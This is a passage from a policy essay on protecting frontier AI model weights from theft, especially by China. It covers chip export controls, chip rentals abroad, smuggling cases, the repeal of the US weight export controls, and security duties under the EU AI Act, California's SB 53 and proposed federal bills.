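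A hacking unit could do a lot with a stolen model running on a few hundred chips. Running the model for a whole economy, or using it to automate AI research, would take vastly more chips, which the state would have to divert from other work. Export controls therefore limit a stolen model's economic value much more than its value for espionage.

### What Washington lets China buy

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules several times. In January 2026 it loosened them for the H200 and similar chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each licence application for these chips individually instead of presuming they will refuse it, as they did before.

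To qualify, a chip must stay below limits on both calculating power and memory speed. The H200 does, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips are too powerful. The exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- Shipments of the product to China and Macau can't exceed half of those to American customers.
- Exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample from each shipment.
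- The buyer checks who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter gives officials a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, so the chips have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China. The US government charges a 25% tariff when they enter.

The new policy at first produced few sales. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

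By November, Beijing had become the bigger obstacle to sales. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China restricted imports to depend less on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, but did not explain why.

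AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter to 25 October, and that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission. If an H200 costs around $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy only about 80,000. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the reported number may be too high. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so any chips there already count as exported.

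### How many chips China has

Nobody outside China has a reliable total. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the ratio of chips to power that Just Security used for the Gulf, that would be about 525,000 Blackwell chips, or a larger number of older, lower-power ones. Even 525,000 H200s could hold more than 32,000 copies of the example model.

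China also makes its own AI chips, mostly designed by Huawei. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so the example model would fit on 16 of them with little memory left for users' requests. China's chip factories use older equipment than TSMC's, and the United States also restricts sales of the fast memory that AI chips need.

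Despite those limits, James thought the H200 had arrived too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had already taken over the market. Their market position reflects Beijing's import policy as much as their quality.

These estimates are rough, but they all suggest that China has enough hardware to run a stolen frontier model at large scale. A shortage would limit training the next model more than running a stolen one, since training can use tens of thousands of chips for months.

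### Renting chips in other countries

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could often rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. The chip's owner was not Chinese and the chip never entered China, so in many cases nobody needed a licence for the Chinese customer to use it.

The *Wall Street Journal* documented two examples in 2025. In the first, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives that held training data. Their company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there and planned to bring the finished model home. Carrying the drives was quicker than sending the data over the internet and attracted less attention.

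In the second example, an American company sold about 2,300 Blackwell chips to an Indonesian telecoms firm. The firm put them in a data centre in Jakarta and rented them to INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai. Lawyers told the newspaper that such deals could be legal if the customer wasn't working for the Chinese military or developing weapons. INF Tech said it did no military research.

Larger companies did the same. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres.

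American officials were slow to restrict Chinese use of compute abroad. In its May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned buyers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that bona fide data centre operators did not have to stop existing activities. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closed much of the gap in controls on rented compute.

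A licence is now needed to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. A licence is also needed if a data centre takes on such customers later. To avoid future export restrictions, operators that already had such customers must get a licence or stop serving them by 17 February 2027. Because the rule applies worldwide, it also restores some of the limits on Chinese customers that the UAE's July exemptions had removed.

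The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies don't need a licence for their own data centres in those countries if the exporter reports the shipments.

The threshold for "significant" compute is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's calculations per second (in trillions) by the bit length of the numbers it uses. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. The chips in Jakarta would be at least three times that number. But 760 H200s could run 47 copies of the example model, so the rule does much more to stop large training runs than to stop a spy agency from renting the compute it needs.

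A Chinese agency might not want to run stolen weights on machines rented abroad, since the operator could discover the weights. Renting could still help the agency indirectly if Chinese companies moved ordinary work abroad, freeing more chips in China.

Companies can also try to stay below the threshold by splitting their work among data centres. BIS adds up the compute at sites that are linked to work as one, but a customer could rent from several unconnected providers. The exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media, is another weak point because the same chips can usually run a language model, and a data centre operator may struggle to tell how its customer is using them.

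According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. It expects Chinese developers to train more of their models at home and serve customers from abroad.

### Smuggling and Megaspeed

Smugglers usually need a buyer that looks legitimate. A company in a country such as Singapore or Malaysia orders servers, says it will use them itself, and sends them on to China. In one case prosecutors announced in December 2025, a group replaced Nvidia's labels on chips with those of an invented brand. In March 2026, prosecutors alleged that people connected with the server maker Super Micro had set up thousands of dummy servers so that inspectors would think the real ones were still there.

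The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The wide range reflects how little officials can see. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, found examples in procurement records of chips reaching buyers that should not have them.

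The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation.

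Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that the executive helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. The two departments have not said how many did, if any. In their statement, they promise action against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", but this is not a criminal charge. Since February 2025, Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, and it says the inquiry is unrelated to espionage, according to Greenwood and Cameron, in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. Megaspeed says the executive left in August 2025.

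Johnson calls Megaspeed Chinese, while the American government calls it Singaporean. The difference matters because Chinese-owned buyers need a licence wherever they operate. The *New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from a Chinese gaming company. A change of owner on paper can turn a forbidden buyer into a permitted one, and an exporter may struggle to find out who really controls the company.

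Megaspeed may not have needed to smuggle chips, because renting chips located in South-East Asia to Chinese customers was often legal before November. Investigators therefore have to find out both where the chips are and who used them.

The two departments say prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, involving chips worth billions of dollars. These cases show officials are catching some smugglers, but not what share of smugglers they catch.

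### Bills on remote access and chip location

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would let BIS control remote access to a chip in the same way as a physical export. BIS based its November rule on powers from 2018 that cover the movement and use of goods, so the rule controls the chips in the data centre, not the rental service itself. A law that mentioned remote access would be harder to challenge in court and harder for a later administration to cancel.

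The Chip Security Act, which members of both chambers of Congress introduced in May 2025, aims to counter smuggling by requiring advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, so it could not reply quickly enough to appear close to that server.

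Location checks would make it harder to fool inspectors with dummy servers, but like G42's tracking system, they are limited when customers hide their identity or chips are switched off. They could also deter legitimate buyers. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking features or back doors. Nvidia denied that they did.

### Foreign companies inside China

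American companies' operations in China could also leak secrets. Foreign cloud companies generally have to work through a Chinese partner that holds the necessary licences. Microsoft's Azure service in China is a separate system run by 21Vianet, and two local companies operate Amazon's cloud regions in Beijing and Ningxia. In 2017 Amazon agreed to sell its Beijing hardware to Sinnet, its partner there, for up to 2 billion yuan.

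Separate systems limit the damage to the rest of the company, because the Chinese partner doesn't get access to data centres elsewhere. They don't protect what is inside the Chinese system from the state's legal demands. The 2017 law that requires citizens to support intelligence work also applies to organisations. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical help to the police and security services, and the Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when those services request data for national security reasons. A company could object, but it is unlikely to persuade an independent court to block the request.

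The existence of these laws doesn't prove that officials have used them against American AI companies. The safest course for a developer is to keep nothing in China that officials would want. A developer that keeps its frontier weights out of the country, as the leading American developers appear to do, can't be forced to hand over a local copy.

Staff pose a harder problem because they may have remote access to systems elsewhere. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft engineers in China were helping to maintain cloud systems for the Pentagon. American "digital escorts" entered the engineers' commands for them, but often lacked the expertise to recognise a harmful one. Within days of the report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for that work.

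Research laboratories in China pose a similar problem. Chinese intelligence can easily reach a researcher in Beijing who can read internal code or join a training team's meetings. Microsoft has had a laboratory there since 1998, and it has trained many of the people who went on to lead Chinese AI companies. Supporters value the talent it brings in, and much of its work is published anyway. Several companies have cut back. IBM closed its research operations in China in 2024, Amazon shut an AI laboratory in Shanghai in 2025, and Microsoft offered to relocate hundreds of its AI and cloud staff from China.

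OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their leading models in mainland China. In September 2025, Anthropic also barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses in China or other unsupported places, even if they operate elsewhere. OpenAI began blocking Chinese developers in July 2024, but Microsoft said at the time that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through Azure data centres outside the country. Such bans reduce casual use, but determined customers can easily get around them, as Chinese companies do when they get data for distillation from resellers.

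### What China wants to keep in

Beijing has begun to worry about its own AI leaking to foreigners. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) describes a Reuters report that officials met companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to China's most advanced models. The officials also considered using the national security law to prosecute people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology.

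In April 2026, Chinese regulators stopped Meta from completing its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Buying a company can legally transfer its staff and know-how to the buyer. The Chinese government has also discouraged leading AI researchers from travelling to the United States, according to press reports in 2025, apparently for fear that they would give away secrets.

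On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to let foreigners use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public and provides for simpler licensing of open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

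Like American policy, the draft treats models as something whose export a government can block. China has more to lose from strict limits, though, because its developers have won foreign users largely by publishing their weights. The House Homeland Security Committee fears that American companies could come to depend on Chinese models and then lose access to newer ones if Beijing restricted their release.

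If Chinese developers train models at home and serve foreign customers from data centres abroad, as SemiAnalysis expects, they may need China's permission to export the models and an American licence for the chips that run them.

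## Government rules on securing weights

The United States wrote export controls on AI models before China drafted its own. A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to send the most advanced weights abroad. Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls* (2025) describes these as the first export controls on model weights. They were never used in practice. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed the controls on weights in November 2026. No general federal law now requires AI developers to protect their weights, though the European Union and California both have some requirements.

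### Category 4E091

American export law gives each controlled item a code. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing*, the code 4E091 covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations if their developers kept the weights private. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. About 30,000 H200 chips running at 40% of their top speed could do 10^26 operations in 100 days.

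A company needed a licence to send such weights to any other country. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), officials would normally refuse one if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies headquartered in any of these places could move weights to most countries without a licence if the data centre met certain security conditions. They couldn't send them to China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

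BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained on controlled American chips. A French developer that had used Nvidia's best chips would have needed permission to sell its closed model to a company in Brazil.

Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country. The rule exempted permanent employees of American and partner companies, so a developer could let its own Chinese or Saudi engineers work with the weights. Customers abroad could also keep using models over the internet. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had long held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server without downloading it hasn't received an export. The controls therefore didn't restrict distillation.

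Anyone could still publish model weights openly. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) attributes this exemption to the government's assessment at the time of the risks and benefits of open models. A company could therefore have published a model trained with 10^27 operations, for anyone in Beijing to use, while its competitor needed a licence to give a similar closed model to one company in Geneva.

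ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that published models could also raise the threshold for other models. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer would have been exempt from the control, because a foreign buyer could download something equally good. Developers could determine whether their models qualified or ask BIS to decide.

### Security conditions for data centres

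An export licence requirement restricts companies that want to send their weights abroad, but it does not stop theft. The rule addressed theft only through its conditions for data centres.

The operator had to meet the security requirements of FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data, plus some extra controls. Server rooms couldn't have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, or an alarm system had to bring a response within 15 minutes. The operator also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

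The weights had to be on machines that no other organisation used, and every connection to them had to have an egress limit. If a thief could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to narrow it to a well-defined interface, such as one for sending requests to the model. For the 2,000-gigabyte model in the earlier example, this rule would apply to any connection that could release about 11 gigabytes a day or more. If the thief could compress the weights sixteenfold, the threshold would fall to about 0.7 gigabytes a day.

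People who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services couldn't enter the data centre unescorted. Those who had worked for Chinese companies needed extra vetting. BIS based these restrictions on past employment rather than nationality. This avoids some of the unfairness of screening by country of birth, but it wouldn't catch a spy whose CV showed no such jobs.

Operators had to assess their likely adversaries themselves, and the conditions didn't specify a class of attacker that the data centre had to withstand. FedRAMP High falls well short of the Top Secret rules that RAND includes in SL5, so a data centre could presumably have met the conditions and still lost its weights to a determined state. But an accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year, and BIS could inspect records and buildings. An operator that failed to comply could lose its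 approved status, and therefore its access to chips, in one country or worldwide.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave operators until January 2026 to meet the main security conditions, eight months longer than for most of the rule. Most of the weights worth stealing were in developers' data centres in the United States, where keeping them required no export licence.

### Would the threshold have worked?

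By late 2026 the threshold would have missed many of the best models. In December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic could have sent those models' weights to a data centre in the Gulf, or sold them to a company there, without a licence under 4E091.

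Better training methods explain much of this. RAND estimates that they make training about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations in December 2026 would be about as good as one trained with 8 × 10^26 when BIS wrote the rule. At Epoch AI's estimate of sixfold, the equivalent would be about 3 × 10^27. A fixed threshold therefore exempts better and better models unless officials keep lowering it, and the rule's only automatic adjustment raised it.

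Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Officials would have needed the developers' own figures, because relying on the public estimates would have put some models in the wrong category.

A compute threshold has the advantage that a developer can calculate whether a model will exceed it before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the model can do. The alternative is to test each model for dangerous abilities. Anthropic tried to base its own policy on such tests and found it was often unclear whether a model had crossed the policy's thresholds. A lower compute threshold, combined with tests for the models above it, would probably have worked better than either alone.

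### Why the rule was dropped

The weights controls were a small part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which was mostly about chips. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the rule's aims as limiting adversaries' access to what they need to build advanced AI, and keeping most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The rule's defenders thought foreign demand for American chips gave Washington a rare chance to require good security in return. Anthropic supported the rule in April 2025, although it would have restricted what the company could do with its own weights.

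Most countries outside the 18 partners had a chip quota equivalent to roughly 50,000 H200s each for 2025 to 2027. Data centre operators with special approval could import more. The quotas applied even to Israel, Switzerland and NATO allies such as Poland and Portugal.

The Commerce Department announced the rescission on 13 May 2025 after complaints from the technology industry and other countries, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025). Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) lists Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Lisa Su of AMD among the rule's critics. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and harmed diplomatic relations. Two days later, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the Abu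 Dhabi campus, which is planned to hold far more chips than the UAE's quota.

These are reasonable objections to worldwide quotas, but weaker objections to requiring developers to protect the frontier models they store abroad. BIS could have dropped the quotas and kept the security conditions, but it abandoned both.

The rule then went unenforced for 18 months. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in its May 2026 decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce had only told its staff not to enforce it. Commerce argued that its press release was just the start of a longer process. GAO disagreed, concluding that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

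BIS repealed most of the rule in November 2026, in the same document that restricted renting chips to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept the rule's worldwide authority over certain foreign-made chips but deleted 4E091, the control on model weights. The announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is about chips and doesn't mention weights. Other export restrictions, such as those on helping weapons programmes or sanctioned buyers, still apply.

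### The duties in force

Developers' remaining obligations are much less specific than the conditions in the abandoned rule. The table compares them with companies' promises to the White House and proposals by members of Congress.

| | Attackers the developer must plan for | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) and its Code of Practice (voluntary) | Under the Code, insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and anyone else the developer expects | The European Commission's AI Office | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possibly an order restricting the model |
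| California's SB 53 (law) | "Internal or external parties", with no level specified | The state's attorney general | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | None announced | Auditors hired by the companies | No legal penalty |
| Proposals in Congress (not law) | Probably left to the regulator | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The government could block a dangerous model |

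Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can add models that took less. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act applies to companies that put a model on the European market, wherever they are based. In June 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in courts and schools, but these are separate from Article 55.

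The Act doesn't define "adequate", so most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show by other means that it obeys the law. Signatories write down which attackers they aim to stop, then adopt measures such as encrypting stored weights, limiting how fast data can leave, and checking the backgrounds of staff with access. They also have to report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it.

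A draft from March 2025 would have required at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. The final version lets each developer set its own security goal. A developer that expects Chinese intelligence to target its model should set a goal that covers attacks by states, but the developer makes this judgement itself. The AI Office may eventually have to decide whether a standard like Anthropic's ASL-3, which does not cover attacks by the most capable states or the best-placed insiders, is adequate for a model that those states want.

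The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than one already available for download. This is sensible, since nobody needs to steal a model when they can download a better one for free. But as Chinese companies publish better models, the exemption could cover more American models, which would then lose the Code's protection.

The AI Office has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that European governments have enough technical expertise to supervise AI agents, and the same shortage would make it hard to assess a frontier developer's security. Inspectors who know how to break into a data centre can also earn far more working for the companies they inspect.

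California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer prevents people inside or outside the company from taking or altering unreleased weights. A developer could comply by publishing fairly weak security plans and carrying them out, but it would break the law if it described strong protections it didn't have.

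SB 53 also uses 10^26 operations as its threshold, but Kaplan's figures are less of a problem for it than they would have been for 4E091. Its main duties apply to a company that has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold and has annual revenue of more than $500 million. Releasing smaller models afterwards doesn't exempt the company. California's technology department must also advise by 1 January 2027 on whether to update the definition.

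The law requires a developer to tell the state about stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, a developer that knew about the theft would probably never have to report it.

Stock market rules partly fill this gap. A company publicly traded in the United States, as Anthropic now is, has to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The attorney general can delay disclosure for national security reasons. The requirement doesn't apply to OpenAI, which is still private.

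### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of all kinds, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

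The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before they know what the auditors will check. The January standards could be useful if they cover the theft of weights and specify an attacker to defend against. RAND's levels would be an obvious basis. However, an auditor paid by the company may go easy on it. Auditors will also need access to sensitive systems, which makes them another target for spies.

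Members of Congress have made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They would leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. That liability probably wouldn't cover what a thief deliberately does with a stolen copy.

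Blocking a model's release doesn't protect its weights, and a foreign state may want the model more because it can't buy access. A law that keeps dangerous models off the market therefore also needs a security requirement. Evaluators working inside a company would at least be well placed to notice poor security. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if it had passed in December 2026, they wouldn't apply until mid-2028.

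Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own, which Politico published in October 2026. Under this draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said this wording wasn't precise enough and promised to rewrite it. If a federal law overrode SB 53 without replacing its security provisions, American developers would have even fewer obligations than they have now.

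The government can also set conditions as a customer. Under the defence authorisation act for 2026, the Pentagon must develop physical and cyber security requirements for the AI systems it buys. A developer could avoid these by turning down military work, but buying rules don't need a new regulator, and the Pentagon has a direct interest in keeping its suppliers' models away from China.

### How large a role should the government have?

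Anthropic and Nevo both think companies will need the government's help to stop the strongest states. There is much less agreement on what that help should be and how much control should come with it.

Sharing threat intelligence has the widest support. An American agency might learn that a foreign service is planning an operation against a particular developer, or that one of the developer's engineers has been meeting a foreign officer. The developer would struggle to discover either on its own. Sharing threat information is one of five groups of recommendations in the House Homeland Security Committee's November report with the Select Committee on the CCP. But agencies want to protect their sources, so they may share a warning only with the few employees who have security clearances, or make it so vague that nobody can act on it.

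Companies would also have to share more information. OpenAI didn't tell the FBI about the 2023 breach of its messaging system, though an agency that had seen the same methods elsewhere would have been better able to judge who was behind it.

Government vetting of staff is more contentious. It could draw on intelligence files and might reveal a paid agent whom a company would miss, but it would also give officials a say in who may work on AI. A rejected researcher might never see the evidence, and a company might hesitate to criticise an administration that could delay its staff's clearances.

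People who fear state control of AI can point to the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory. A similar law for AI would protect training secrets from China, but it would also let officials decide what researchers may publish and what the public may know about the most powerful models. If agencies kept copies of the weights for their own use, spies would have more places to steal them from.

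Supporters of a larger government role can answer that frontier models are already important to national security, and that leaving them poorly defended lets a foreign government take control of them instead. But the Diffusion Rule should make them cautious about relying on Washington. One administration wrote detailed security conditions, and the next announced in a press release four months later that it wouldn't enforce them. The July 2026 exemptions for the UAE also left doubts about what officials had considered besides security. A developer that gave up its independence in return for protection couldn't be sure that security would remain the officials' priority.

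Rules can also slow companies down. Under the Diffusion Rule, even an American cloud company with worldwide approval had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a data centre in a new location. Large data centres take longer than that to build, so a company that planned ahead might have lost little time. A similar delay before moving weights to spare servers during a war would be much more harmful.

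Bengio and colleagues describe a general dilemma for policymakers. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. The 10^26 threshold is an example of the first problem, since it was out of date within two years. Waiting is particularly bad in the case of theft, because the best evidence that security was too weak would be a stolen model.

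Some kinds of government help carry less risk of state control than others. Nevo proposes that government hackers test a developer's defences every three months. They would need access for a limited time, and Congress could forbid them to copy the weights or use what they learned for anything else. Requiring security clearances for staff and government permission to release models would give officials lasting power over the company. A government could begin with warnings, tests and a duty to report thefts, and find out how much these improve security before asking for more.
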